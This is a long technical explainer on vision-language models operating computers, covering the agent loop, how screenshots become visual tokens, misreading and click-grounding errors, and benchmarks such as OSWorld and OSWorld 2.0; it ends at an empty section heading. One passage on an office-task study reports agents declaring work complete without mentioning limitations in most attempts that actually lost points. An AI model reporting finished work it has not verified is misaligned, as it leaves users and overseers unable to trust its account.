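# Vision-language models as computer-use agents: how they read screens, plan and act

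## From a screenshot to a mouse click: the parts of a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent is a system that operates software to reach a goal stated in words. It works much as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Its central part is a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input. An ordinary program called the harness takes screenshots, builds the prompt, carries out the model's actions and enforces limits on time and steps.

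Working through the screen lets an agent use software that has no programming interface. A great deal of business software lacks one, but nearly all of it has windows and buttons. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team and the research group XLANG Lab on an agent of that name, lists legacy systems, professional tools and dynamic websites among the software that an agent can often operate only through the screen.

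### The loop

The user gives an instruction. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, along with the instruction and some record of what has happened so far. The model responds, usually with some reasoning followed by an action, such as a click at specific coordinates. The harness performs the action, waits for the screen to settle, takes a new screenshot and calls the model again. The wait was three seconds in the tests for *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows.

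Each call to the model is a turn, which may return one action or several. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or impossible, or when the loop reaches the harness's limit. A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt, including its screenshots, reasoning and actions.

The model receives no information about the screen between screenshots. Sager, Meyer and colleagues reviewed 87 agents in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* and found that researchers commonly assume the screen stays still between actions. But if an email arrives or a pop-up moves while the model is generating its response, the change won't appear in the model's input until the next screenshot, and its click may land where the target used to be.

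### Inside the model

A typical VLM, such as the one described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), has three parts. The image encoder turns the pixels into a grid of vectors, which are lists of numbers that each describe one small patch of the image. The connector, a small two-layer network that the Qwen team calls a merger, combines each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one vector, called a visual token, of the length that the language model expects. The language model then processes visual tokens and word tokens in one sequence and writes its answer as text, token by token.

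The parts differ greatly in size. The default encoder in Qwen3-VL has about 400 million parameters, while the language model in the largest version has 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. The connector is also small. The first stage of pretraining, which uses about 67 billion tokens, updates only the connector, and later stages train all three parts together.

In this design, the language model never handles pixels, so if the encoder or connector drops a detail, further reasoning over the same image can't recover it. The model's output is text, so a click is a few characters containing two numbers, which the harness has to parse and turn into a mouse event.

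### The loop as a policy

Researchers write the loop in the notation of decision theory. At step t the computer is in a state sₜ, and the agent receives an observation oₜ, here a screenshot. Given an instruction i, the agent draws an action aₜ from a policy π, which is a probability distribution over possible actions. In the simplest version that Sager and colleagues give, the policy depends only on the instruction and the current screenshot. Most tasks need memory as well, so the useful form is

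aₜ ~ π( · | i, hₜ ), where hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

and hₜ is the history up to and including the current screenshot. The computer then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, which depends on sₜ and aₜ and partly on chance, since networks lag and pages load at their own pace. At the end an evaluator, the program or model that scores the attempt, inspects the result. Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *OSWorld*, define their tasks in this way, as a partially observable Markov decision process with a goal attached.

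"Partially observable" means that oₜ contains much less information than sₜ. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists application memory, files, databases and network state among the things a screenshot may leave out. For example, a spreadsheet cell that displays 200 looks the same whether it holds the number or a formula that yields it. Two different states can therefore produce identical screenshots but call for different next actions, and the agent can tell them apart only by using the history or looking further.

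In practice the harness also shortens the history, because screenshots take up much of the model's input. In their 2024 tests, Xie and colleagues gave the model the three most recent observation-action pairs. The Qwen-CUA harness keeps up to 20 screenshots and only the text from older steps.

### One cell in a spreadsheet

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports a study of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and illustrates it with a task small enough to take apart. The agent gets a workbook, Supplies.xlsx, which looks like this:

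| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Item | May | June |
| 2 | Paper | 120 | 130 |
| 3 | Ink | 48 | 52 |
| 4 | Tape | 16 | 18 |
| 5 | Total | 184 | |

The agent's task is to fill in the June total in cell C5 and save. In the illustration, the model makes three calls: a click at (210, 237), the keystrokes "200, Enter", and `finish`. Producing those calls requires five jobs.

Perception is reading 130, 52 and 18 from the image and seeing that they are under "June". Planning is deciding that the June total means the sum of those three numbers, working out that the sum is 200, and choosing to put it in C5. Grounding is locating C5 on the screen, at 210 across and 237 down. Action generation is writing the click and the keystrokes in the exact form the harness accepts. Verification comes after the keystrokes and before `finish`. The agent looks at the sheet again and ends the task only after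 it sees 200 in C5 and "Saved" beside the file name.

The jobs depend on each other. If the model had planned to type a SUM formula over C2 to C4, Excel would have done the arithmetic, and misreading a digit in those cells would not have affected the total.

After `finish`, a grader with no model in it opens the saved file and checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells have not changed. Here is how a slip in each job might look to someone watching:

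| Job | A possible slip | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The model reads 18 as 16 | A clean click on C5, then a plausible but wrong 198 |
| Planning | The model adds up both months | 384 in C5, with every digit read correctly |
| Grounding | The model means C5 but gives a point one row too high | 200 in C4, on top of the 18, and C5 still empty |
| Action generation | The model leaves out Enter | 200 in a cell that is still in editing mode, and perhaps nothing new in the file |
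| Verification | The model calls `finish` without looking | Any of the above, and a report that the work is done |

The grounding slip causes two errors, because it also spoils a cell that was right. The perception slip is the hardest to notice, since nothing on the screen looks out of place. It is also the most common. The leading models in the study lost few points overall, mostly to misreading.

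The saved file alone often doesn't show which job failed. A wrong total of 198 could come from a misread digit or from bad addition. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) criticizes benchmarks that score only the end state for this reason, and notes that an agent that makes keyboard errors needs a different remedy from one that clicks imprecisely. OSWorld-Pro therefore splits more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Language models judge each subgoal, and Dong checked these models against human annotations.

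Wu and Yang (2026), in *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk*, divide the work slightly differently, into observation, grounding, planning, memory, execution and verification. The addition is memory, which matters far more in a task of three hundred calls than in one of three.

### One model or several, pixels or text

A native agent uses one model for all these jobs, while a modular agent divides them, typically between a planner and a grounding model. In the spreadsheet task, the planner would write something like "click cell C5", and the grounding model would take that phrase and the screenshot and return (210, 237). The project page for XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* distinguishes general models, for which computer use is one ability among many, from specialised models, which developers train only for computer use, and agentic frameworks, which organise one or more models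 into a workflow. A general or specialised model that works alone is a native agent as defined here, and a framework that combines a planner with a grounding model is modular.

The modular design lets developers pair a strong reasoner that clicks badly with a small model that clicks well. In mid-2025 this paid off handsomely. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) put frameworks at 45 to 61% of tasks in July of that year, against 35 to 44% for the leading general models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 managed between 9.1% and 23.0% by itself, depending on how many steps it had, and 53.1% inside a framework called GTA1. (Frameworks add orchestration of their own, so the jump is not a clean measure of what better grounding buys.)

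The split limits the grounding model's information about the plan to a short description. A native agent doesn't have this limit, and developers can train it on whole trajectories. By August 2026, Qwen-CUA, a native agent that uses only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, had reached 86.2% on the same benchmark, well above the previous year's frameworks.

Developers also choose what input the agent receives. Besides screenshots, a harness can supply a web page's source code or the accessibility tree, which is the operating system's text description of the elements in a window, with their roles, names and positions. With an accessibility tree, the agent doesn't have to tell a blurry 18 from a 16, and it gets a button's position as a number. But text inputs can be missing, inaccurate or very long. Sager and colleagues note that the Windows version of the tree is often incomplete, particularly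 for older applications, and Xie and colleagues found that an accessibility tree's lowest-level entries alone can run to tens of thousands of tokens. In the office study, the page source would have been useless for reading the grid, because Excel for the web draws much of its interface as a picture.

Sager and colleagues consider it an open question whether supplying both kinds of input helps, since the extra material can also distract the model.

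### History: from page text to screenshots

The figures in this part are historical and don't describe any current system. Early research trained small agents by trial and error on artificial web pages. When large language models arrived, researchers gave them the text of web pages, since their training data included so much HTML. Sager and colleagues surveyed 87 agents from work published between 2018 and 2024, and 35 of them relied on text alone. These agents did well where the HTML was clean and uniform. But on Mind2Web, a collection of tasks from real websites, their success rates stayed below 10%, while an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4V to process images of the page reached up to 38%. The agents also differed in their models, so the comparison at best suggests that the images helped.

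CogAgent, which Hong and colleagues presented in December 2023, was an early VLM built specifically for graphical interfaces. When Xie and colleagues tested it on a full desktop in 2024, with screenshots alone and a limit of 15 steps, it completed 1.11% of tasks. The best screenshot-only result was 5.80%, and the best overall, 12.24%, came from GPT-4 using only the accessibility tree. Xie and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the screenshot-only setting "should be the ultimate configuration in the long run", because it requires only that the software appear on a screen.

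Two companies soon acted on that view. Anthropic introduced computer use with its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025 with a system called Computer-Using Agent. By July 2025, XLANG Lab had measured a score of 43.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet working alone.

### OSWorld, OSWorld 2.0 and two ways to count

Most claims about progress in this field are based on two benchmarks. OSWorld contains 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop, using programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Testers may exclude eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, leaving 361. Each task has an instruction, a prepared starting state and an evaluator script. For 30 tasks, the correct response is to say that the request is impossible. Computer science students who had not used the software before took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded on 72.36% of them.

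XLANG Lab collected about 300 complaints about that version and released a repaired one, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. Some tasks had broken because websites had changed or had begun to block automated visitors. In others, the evaluator rejected correct work. For example, one task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, but the blank line between them could reasonably be spaced either way. The team mostly changed the evaluators rather than the instructions.

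It also kept the human score of about 72% from the original study. That score came from students using unfamiliar software on tasks that still had the faults. Scoring 86% is an achievement for an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent is better than an experienced office worker.

OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, tests agents on long tasks. It has 108 workflows, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts, bank records and a previous report. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Some tasks change while the agent is working because a new message arrives. Others require the agent to ask a simulated user for a missing fact.

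Pass-or-fail scoring is too coarse for tasks of this length, since it treats an agent that did nothing and an agent that missed one last detail alike. The evaluators in OSWorld 2.0 therefore check each final result against an average of 27.25 checkpoints. If pⱼ is the share of the checkpoints that the agent met in task j, with each checkpoint counted by its weight, the two headline figures over N tasks are

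binary completion = (number of tasks with pⱼ = 1) / N

partial completion = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on a harness for long tasks, define the two measures essentially this way. A finished task adds 1 to both counts. An unfinished task adds between 0 and 1 to partial completion and nothing to the other count, so partial completion can never be the lower of the two.

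Partial credit can be generous, as the spreadsheet task shows. Suppose the grader gave equal weight to its two checks: that C5 shows 200 and that nothing else has changed. An agent that typed 198 would get half marks, and so would an agent that never touched the file. To guard against this, OSWorld 2.0 had its checkpoints reviewed to confirm that each one represented meaningful progress.

Qwen-CUA scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, but on OSWorld 2.0 it got 18.5% under binary scoring and 48.4% with partial credit. These scores imply that it finished 20 of the 108 workflows and earned an average of about 37% of the available credit on the other 88.

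Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Qwen-CUA had only the screen, mouse and keyboard, whereas the agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* could also run shell commands inside the virtual machine. The tests also differ in which model simulates the user and judges the less clear-cut checkpoints. The original OSWorld 2.0 tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while *LongHorizon-Harness* used Qwen3.7-Plus, which also ran the agent.

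## Reading the screen: how pixels become tokens and what gets misread

For a computer-use agent, perception means recovering the text, values, layout and state of a screen from an image of it. Layout connects a number to its row and column headings. State includes whether a box is ticked, a button is greyed out or a file has finished saving. Perception is separate from grounding, which means locating the place on the screen to act. An agent can click the right cell and still type the wrong total because it misread a digit.

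Both kinds of error turn up in failed attempts. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, examined 619 failures by six models on long desktop tasks. Ten graduate researchers traced each failure to the earliest damaging action that the agent never undid. The root cause was a misread or overlooked detail in 5.8% of cases and a misjudged page, login or save state in 8.0%. In another 6.0%, the agent chose the right element but its click or drag landed elsewhere. The study's "perception" category covers 36.1% of failures, but more than half of those involve ineffective actions or misjudged progress, which have more to do with planning and memory.

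### From pixels to visual tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is a good example because its design is public. Its encoder first cuts the screenshot into square patches, 16 pixels on a side. A patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, and a learned linear map turns these 768 numbers into one vector.

The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, self-attention updates each patch's vector with information from the other patches, weighted by relevance. A digit often straddles two patches, and this mixing lets the encoder treat the halves as one shape.

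The merger then joins these vectors in blocks of four, so each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels. *ResVision* (AllSpark team, 2026), which probed the encoder of the newer Qwen3.8, describes the same patch size and merging. In that model, the 3,072 colour values that each token covers become a vector of 2,048 numbers.

Self-attention has no built-in sense of order, so the model also needs to know where each patch was. Qwen3-VL uses rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of numbers in a vector by angles proportional to the patch's row and column. For a single direction, if q and k are the vectors that the model compares, m and n their positions, and R(m) the rotation for position m, then

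(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · (R(n − m)k)

The result depends on the distance between the two positions. The language model uses a version with separate components for time, height and width, so a visual token keeps its row and column after it joins the text in one sequence. Without the row and column, the model would have the numbers in a table but little information about which heading each one belonged under.

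Qwen3-VL has a second route for visual detail, called DeepStack. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, it takes vectors from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. Features from earlier encoder layers can then reach the language model directly, without making the sequence longer.

### What a screenshot costs

At one token per 32 by 32 pixels, an image W pixels wide and H pixels high costs about

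visual tokens = (W / 32) × (H / 32)

*VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark that presents long texts to models as images, gives an equivalent formula for Qwen3-VL. For common screen sizes it works out as follows:

| Screenshot | Size in pixels | Grid of tokens | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small laptop | 1280 × 800 | 40 × 25 | 1,000 |
| Full HD | 1920 × 1080 | 60 × 33.75 | about 2,000 |
| 4K | 3840 × 2160 | 120 × 67.5 | about 8,100 |
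| 4K, shrunk to 1280 wide | 1280 × 720 | 40 × 22.5 | about 900 |

Real grids have whole rows, so the exact counts differ slightly.

The number of tokens used for the same image varies between models. Qwen3-VL turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 784 tokens. Its predecessor used 14-pixel patches in groups of four, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), and needed 1,024 tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of that size into 4,096 patches and then averages them down to 256 tokens, each of which covers 56 by 56 pixels.

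An agent takes a new screenshot on nearly every turn, so developers have good reason to shrink the images. Going from 4K to 1280 pixels wide saves almost nine tenths of the tokens, but it cuts the width and height of everything on the screen to a third. A 24-pixel icon becomes 8 pixels wide, and sixteen such icons would fit in the area one token covers. A digit 12 pixels tall shrinks to 4, and at that height a 6 and an 8 look much alike. This happens before the encoder runs, so a better model can't recover the lost detail.

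### Details that survive and details that don't

The encoder loses detail too. The AllSpark team trained linear decoders to reconstruct small regions of an image from Qwen3.8's visual tokens, one level of fineness at a time. For patterns that repeated more often than about every 42 pixels, the decoders explained less than half of the variation. The team also compared two versions of a fine striped pattern, one with light and dark swapped. The two versions' vectors were far apart just after the first step, with a cosine distance of 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 2, but nearly identical in the final tokens, at 0.07.

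These results should be interpreted carefully, because current models read ordinary screen text well even though its strokes are much finer than 42 pixels. A token can apparently record that a patch shows an 8 without recording enough detail to redraw it. Thin lines, textures and exact shapes are more likely to be lost, because they don't belong to familiar categories that a token could record instead of the pixels.

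Sometimes a detail survives encoding but the language model fails to use it. The AllSpark team placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A simple classifier using the visual tokens got the count right every time. The full model was right at least 93% of the time with fewer than ten shapes, 27% with exactly ten, and never with more than ten. As the model counted, its attention moved roughly one column of tokens per object, which stops working when several objects share a column. Crowded toolbars and narrow table rows might cause similar errors, though the test used only plain shapes.

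### Larger inputs and closer looks

Early VLMs accepted only one image size. The original Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). That would shrink a 24-pixel icon on a 1280 by 800 screen to about 8 pixels wide and 13 tall. CogAgent, an interface model from 2023, avoided the limit by adding a branch for high-resolution images. Other developers cut large images into tiles and ran the existing low-resolution encoder on each.

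Most recent models instead process images at their native resolution, so the number of tokens grows with image size. Qwen2-VL introduced this to the Qwen series. The model behind *HyMobileAgent* (2026), a phone agent from the Hy Vision Team, accepts images up to 4K without resizing, which the team chose to preserve tiny icons and dense text.

More pixels don't always produce a better agent. In *ScaleCUA*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) raised the maximum training resolution of a small model from 1080p to 2K. Its accuracy at locating elements in high-resolution professional software rose from 42.3% to 45.5%, but its success rate fell from 12.4% to 11.2% on OSWorld and from 23.3% to 13.4% on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. The team suspects the model overfitted to pixel-level detail. The drop on AndroidWorld is harder to attribute to chance than the one on OSWorld, which amounts to only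 four or five tasks.

Another remedy is to crop part of the screen and enlarge it. If the harness has kept the original 4K screenshot, a crop from it restores pixels lost in shrinking. A crop from the shrunken image adds no information, but enlarging it can still help because it spreads the same pixels over more tokens. One of the AllSpark team's examples is a photograph of a shoe with four white stripes. At the original size, the stripes covered two tokens and the model counted three stripes. Enlarging either the shoe or the whole photograph fourfold spread the stripes over eight tokens, and the model counted all four.

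A crop also removes context. In the supplies workbook, a close-up of 130, 52 and 18 no longer includes the word "June". The AllSpark team measured a related problem by encoding the same small patch inside ever tighter crops. With the full image, the model's vectors matched the patch to its original location every time, but with the tightest crop they did so only 28% of the time. The team's remedy is to return the enlarged crop together with the full image and a box marking where the crop came from. Combined with automatic enlargement of the first view, this raised average scores by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points over an existing crop-and-zoom method, across four models and 29 benchmarks. Those benchmarks test general image understanding, so the gain for agents may be different. (Zooming can also make clicks more accurate, which is a matter of grounding.)

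### Screenshots, accessibility trees and page source

Text from the operating system or the browser spares an agent much of this, but each kind of input has its own gaps:

| Input | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Everything visible, including charts, colours and overlapping windows | Anything scrolled out of view, and the formula behind a displayed value |
| Accessibility tree | Names, roles and exact positions of elements | Controls that the developer left unnamed, and most drawn content |
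| Page source | The text and structure of a web page, including parts out of view | Anything a script paints as pixels, and every program outside the browser |

Accessibility trees have large gaps. Developers write the descriptions in them mainly for screen readers, which read interfaces aloud to blind users, and often leave descriptions out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, checked nearly 50,000 Android screens that researchers had published in 2024 for training and testing agents. Of the elements that needed a description because they showed no text, 57% had one. For input controls such as text fields, checkboxes and switches, the figure was 27%. Some of the undescribed images were probably decorative, so the true coverage is somewhat higher. The contents of web pages embedded in an app didn't appear in the tree at all.

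Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found a bias that makes agents relying on the tree look more capable than they are. Among tappable icons without text, those that people used in the recorded tasks were 9 percentage points more likely to have descriptions than the others on the same screens. A benchmark built from such recordings would therefore test agents on targets that are easier to identify than the typical icon.

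Liu and colleagues found that desktop accessibility trees often lacked attributes and that Apple's phones and tablets restrict access to layout information, so they used an image model to estimate where elements were. *Tactile* (2026), a system that combines accessibility data with text recognition, lists stale entries among the difficulties. Text recognition can fill some gaps, but it fails on low-contrast text, unusual fonts and controls that have only an icon.

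Even so, in tests for *A11y-Compressor* (2026), agents given a text version of the tree completed substantially more tasks than agents given screenshots. The screenshot-based agents often clicked in the wrong place. But the text version didn't distinguish an open dialog box from the window behind it, so agents tried to use buttons that the dialog was blocking. In a screenshot, the dialog visibly covers those buttons. The tree's advantage also depends partly on how often screenshot-based agents misclick, and the best models now click very accurately.

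Reading the page source is almost useless for applications drawn on a canvas, such as Excel for the web. In an ordinary web page, each table cell is an element in the source, with its text inside. A canvas is a blank rectangle that a script paints pixel by pixel, so a cell showing 130 isn't an element, and the text "130" may not appear in the source. An agent confined to the browser has to read the picture, unless the developer has built a separate text layer for screen readers.

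### Training a model to read interfaces

General text recognition comes mostly from pretraining. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team collected 30 million images containing text and labelled them using specialised recognition models and an earlier Qwen model, with no human annotation. The team then generated about 30 million more examples to cover 29 additional languages.

Reading an interface requires knowledge that this data doesn't supply, such as what an unlabelled gear icon does or which tab is active, so developers add a stage of training on screens. Liu and colleagues built 471,000 examples for this purpose. In some, the model describes an element's appearance, reads its text, locates it in the layout or explains its function. In others, it captions the whole screen or describes what changed between two screenshots.

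Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UItron*, began with a similar stage, which covered captioning, text recognition, questions about screens and grounding. They grouped all the questions about one screenshot into a single conversation, so that the model had to process the image only once. Their results, measured after a further stage of training on actions, show where the gains were:

| Test | Base model (Qwen2.5-VL) | UItron-72B |
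|---|---|---|
| Describing an element (caption score) | 58.5 | 87.4 |
| Reading an element's text | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| Reading a page's heading | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| Answering questions about web pages (VisualWebBench) | 80.2 | 80.5 |

The base model could already read the text in an element, and training did not change its score on that task. The large improvement was in describing what elements are. Part of that gain may be stylistic, since the caption score is higher when a description overlaps with human-written ones, and training can teach a model to phrase its answers that way.

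The Hy Vision Team trains its model's perception in a cycle. It generates artificial interfaces, trains the model on them, tests it, and uses the errors to decide what to generate next, with extra examples for icons.

A model can be good at answering questions about a single screen and still fail at most tasks on a computer. The largest ScaleCUA model correctly answered 94.4% of the hardest multiple-choice questions in a test of interface understanding, against 64.6% for a bigger general model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. But the same ScaleCUA model completed only 17.7% of tasks on OSWorld, with 50 steps allowed. These figures are from 2025, and agents have improved greatly since.

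### Fifty-two office tasks from screenshots alone

The study that Artificial Analysis published in December 2026, which is also the source of the supplies example, provides the clearest recent evidence on misreading. Each task gives a model a short brief and some Office files to edit in the browser. The model has 15 browser tools, a tool for running several actions in one call and a tool for finishing. It gets no accessibility tree, no text from inside the document and no direct access to the files. Most tasks allow 120 turns, or 170 if the model must deliver a second file, and all have a two-hour limit. A deterministic grader checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

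OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%, all at their maximum reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder, including revising them until a model failed, but found none that was fair and still separated the top models on browser use.

The leading models lost most of their points on two tasks that require following a drawn line. Opus lost no points anywhere else, and the same two tasks explain over nine tenths of Astra's losses and over four fifths of the losses for Terra and Sol. Without them, the scores would be 100% for Opus, 99.9% for Astra, 99.6% for Terra and 99.5% for Sol. Following a line depends on exact shape over a long distance, a kind of detail that visual tokens preserved poorly in the AllSpark tests. The same mechanism may be at work here, but that is a guess, since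 those tests probed a different company's encoder.

Artificial Analysis also audited the points lost by seven models and attributed between 48% and 100% of each model's losses to reading errors. Five of the models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. The percentages are shares of lost points, so a model that scores 98% can have lost at most about two points to reading errors.

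Misreading accounted for a much smaller share of failures in a shopping app. *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated phone apps, reports a manual check of 1,287 steps from failed tasks involving prices, discounts and quantities. Its developers inspected the screenshots themselves, reasoning that a model prone to misreading can't reliably judge whether another model misread. They found one reading error, and almost all the other failures came from counting, comparing or calculating. The check covered three agents, one of them based on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two results are compatible if the leading agents on office tasks now rarely make mistakes in arithmetic and logic, so that misreading causes most of their few remaining errors.

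With 52 tasks, one complete failure lowers the score by 1.9 points, so the ranking of the top four depends on the two line-following tasks. The study is good evidence that leading models can operate a familiar office suite through the screen, including making precise clicks. It provides little evidence about engineering software, medical records or a company's in-house tools, which are rarer in training data and often have more crowded screens. The main tasks also don't test endurance, so Artificial Analysis built 25 longer banking tasks, with a median of ten source files and a limit of 350 to 900 turns.

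The agents' own reports are a poor guide to whether they misread something. Each model had instructions to finish once it believed the work was complete. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. An agent that reads 18 as 16 may well make the same mistake when it checks. Repeating the task doesn't reliably help either. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt.

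Artificial Analysis then gave models the same briefs and files with no browser, only tools to run code, view an image and end the task. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher than they had in the browser. Since they had been losing few or no points to clicks, much of that gain probably came from getting values as text. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, and one by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On the banking tasks, code cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and about 90% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

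## Finding the place to click: grounding words in screen coordinates

Grounding means finding where on the screen to act, given a screenshot and a description of an element, such as "cell C5" or "the Save button". Models usually return a point (x, y), though some return a box around the element.

Most tests of grounding use the same score. Annotators draw a box around the correct element in each screenshot, and an answer counts as a hit if its point falls inside the box. Over N items,

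accuracy = (number of points with x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max and y_min ≤ y ≤ y_max) / N

A point near the edge of a button rightly scores the same as one in the middle, because clicking either would press the button.

Most of the figures come from three benchmarks. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on training native agents, describes two of them. ScreenSpot-v2 has 1,269 targets on phones, desktops and web pages, mostly in screenshots smaller than 2560 by 1440 pixels. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,555 small targets in screenshots of up to 5120 by 2880. It focuses on professional software for programming, design, engineering and science, according to the paper that introduced it, *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025). The third benchmark, OSWorld-G, comes from *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025). It has 564 items on screens of ordinary size, taken from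 agents' attempts at OSWorld tasks.

### What a hit-or-miss score leaves out

Some instructions fit more than one element. *GUI-Actor* (2025), a paper on a grounding method from Microsoft and two universities, gives the example "check shopping cart". Clicking the words "shopping cart" in the middle of the page would work, but annotators drew the target box around only the icon at the top right, so the click counts as a miss.

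In other cases the element isn't on the screen. A planner might ask for the Firefox icon when there isn't one, and the model should decline. OSWorld-G has 54 items of this kind. Of the 13 models that Xie, Deng and colleagues tested, eight never declined, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined on 38.9% of them. The ScreenSpot benchmarks have a target box for every item, so they don't penalize a model for always returning a point.

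The score also counts every miss the same, wherever it lands. A click on the wrong cell of the supplies workbook can spoil data, while a click on an empty part of the toolbar does nothing. *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of clinical software, partly accounts for consequences by failing every later step in a task after one wrong click. That is harsher than real use, where an agent can often undo the mistake.

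### Text, marks and attention

The simplest way for a model to specify where to click is to write the coordinates as text. It produces "210, 237" as it would any other numbers, usually digit by digit, so any VLM can do this without a change in design. But ordinary training on text treats all wrong digits alike, even though writing 310 instead of 210 moves the click by 100 pixels and writing 211 moves it by only one.

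Models give coordinates either in pixels or on a fixed scale. *LookAnything* (2026), which converted several models' outputs to one format, reports that Qwen2.5-VL uses the pixels of the input image, while Qwen3-VL uses a scale from 0 to 1,000 for each axis. Gemini models put y before x. Positions on a fixed scale, known as normalised coordinates, stay the same when the harness shrinks the screenshot, but they are coarser. One step on the 0-to-1,000 scale is about 5 pixels on a screen 5,120 pixels wide.

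Numbered marks turn grounding into a multiple-choice problem. A separate detector finds the elements in the screenshot and draws a numbered box around each one. The model answers with a number, and the harness clicks the centre of that box. This can help a model that reasons well but writes poor coordinates. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 20.1% on ScreenSpot-v2 by itself and 80.7% with the OmniParser detector. However, the model can choose only from the elements the detector finds. With OmniParser, GPT-4o hit 92.3% of desktop text targets but only 60.9% of desktop icons.

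GUI-Actor dispenses with numbers. Where the coordinates would go, the model writes a special token, whose vector z carries information from both the instruction and the screenshot. A small added network compares z with a vector zᵢ for each of the M visual patches and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(z · zᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(z · zⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. The patches with the highest weights are the candidates for the click. In training, all patches that overlap the annotated box share the target weight equally. If a button covers four patches, each has a target of 1/4, so training doesn't penalise the model for missing the exact centre. When the system runs, a second small model, the verifier, can check up to 20 candidates. It receives the screenshot with a red circle marking one candidate at a time, and the system clicks the first that passes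 a confidence threshold.

GUI-Actor was trained on about a million screenshots. Its 7-billion-parameter model, built on Qwen2.5-VL, scored 44.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, or 47.7% with the verifier. In a comparison on the same data with the older Qwen2-VL, the attention method scored 40.7% and text coordinates 15.6%. On ScreenSpot-v2, which has smaller screens, the scores were much closer, at 89.5% and 87.0%. Text coordinates were a handicap in that experiment, but models that use them have since outscored GUI-Actor.

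In another experiment, the team froze Qwen2-VL-7B and trained only the added parts (about 100 million parameters). The share of ScreenSpot-Pro targets it hit rose from 1.6% as released to 22.9%, or 35.8% with the verifier. The original model apparently already had a good deal of information about where elements were but couldn't express it as coordinates. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) builds on a similar idea, using attention that the VLM already computes, and criticises GUI-Actor's extra network for needing a warm-up stage of training.

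### A missing factor of 1.5

Coordinates mean little without the size of the image they refer to. Suppose the harness takes a screenshot of a 1920 by 1200 screen and shrinks it to 1280 by 800 before sending it to the model. The model correctly places cell C5 at (210, 237). Since 1920 / 1280 = 1200 / 800 = 1.5, the harness must click at

(210 × 1.5, 237 × 1.5) = (315, 355.5)

or about (315, 356) in whole pixels. If the developer forgets this step, the mouse goes to (210, 237) on the real screen, which is the spot that appeared at (140, 158) in the model's image. An observer sees a click well above and to the left of C5 and may conclude that the model is bad at grounding, although its answer was right.

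You can recognize this omission from where the clicks land. A click near the top left corner is almost correct, but one at the bottom right is off by 640 pixels across and 400 down. A model that merely grounds badly wouldn't miss in such a regular pattern.

On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the same cell is at about (164, 296), and the harness has to multiply the first number by the screen's width and the second by its height, then divide both by 1,000. *CutVerse* (2026), a benchmark of media editing, ran Qwen3-VL with a scale that ends at 999, so it divides by 999 instead. When the model gives pixels, they refer to an image whose sides the software has rounded to multiples of 32. A screenshot 1,080 pixels high becomes 1,088, enough to shift a click near the bottom by 8 pixels.

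A model can also score badly because it fails to find the target, even when its coordinates are read in the right units. The medical-imaging paper *Think Before You Locate* (2026) checked for a units error by scoring the same answers both as pixels and as positions on the 0–1000 scale. For one small Qwen3.5 model, the average overlap with the correct boxes was 4.52% when read as pixels and 4.55% on the 0–1000 scale, so a units error didn't explain the low score.

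### Jedi: labels from synthetic interfaces

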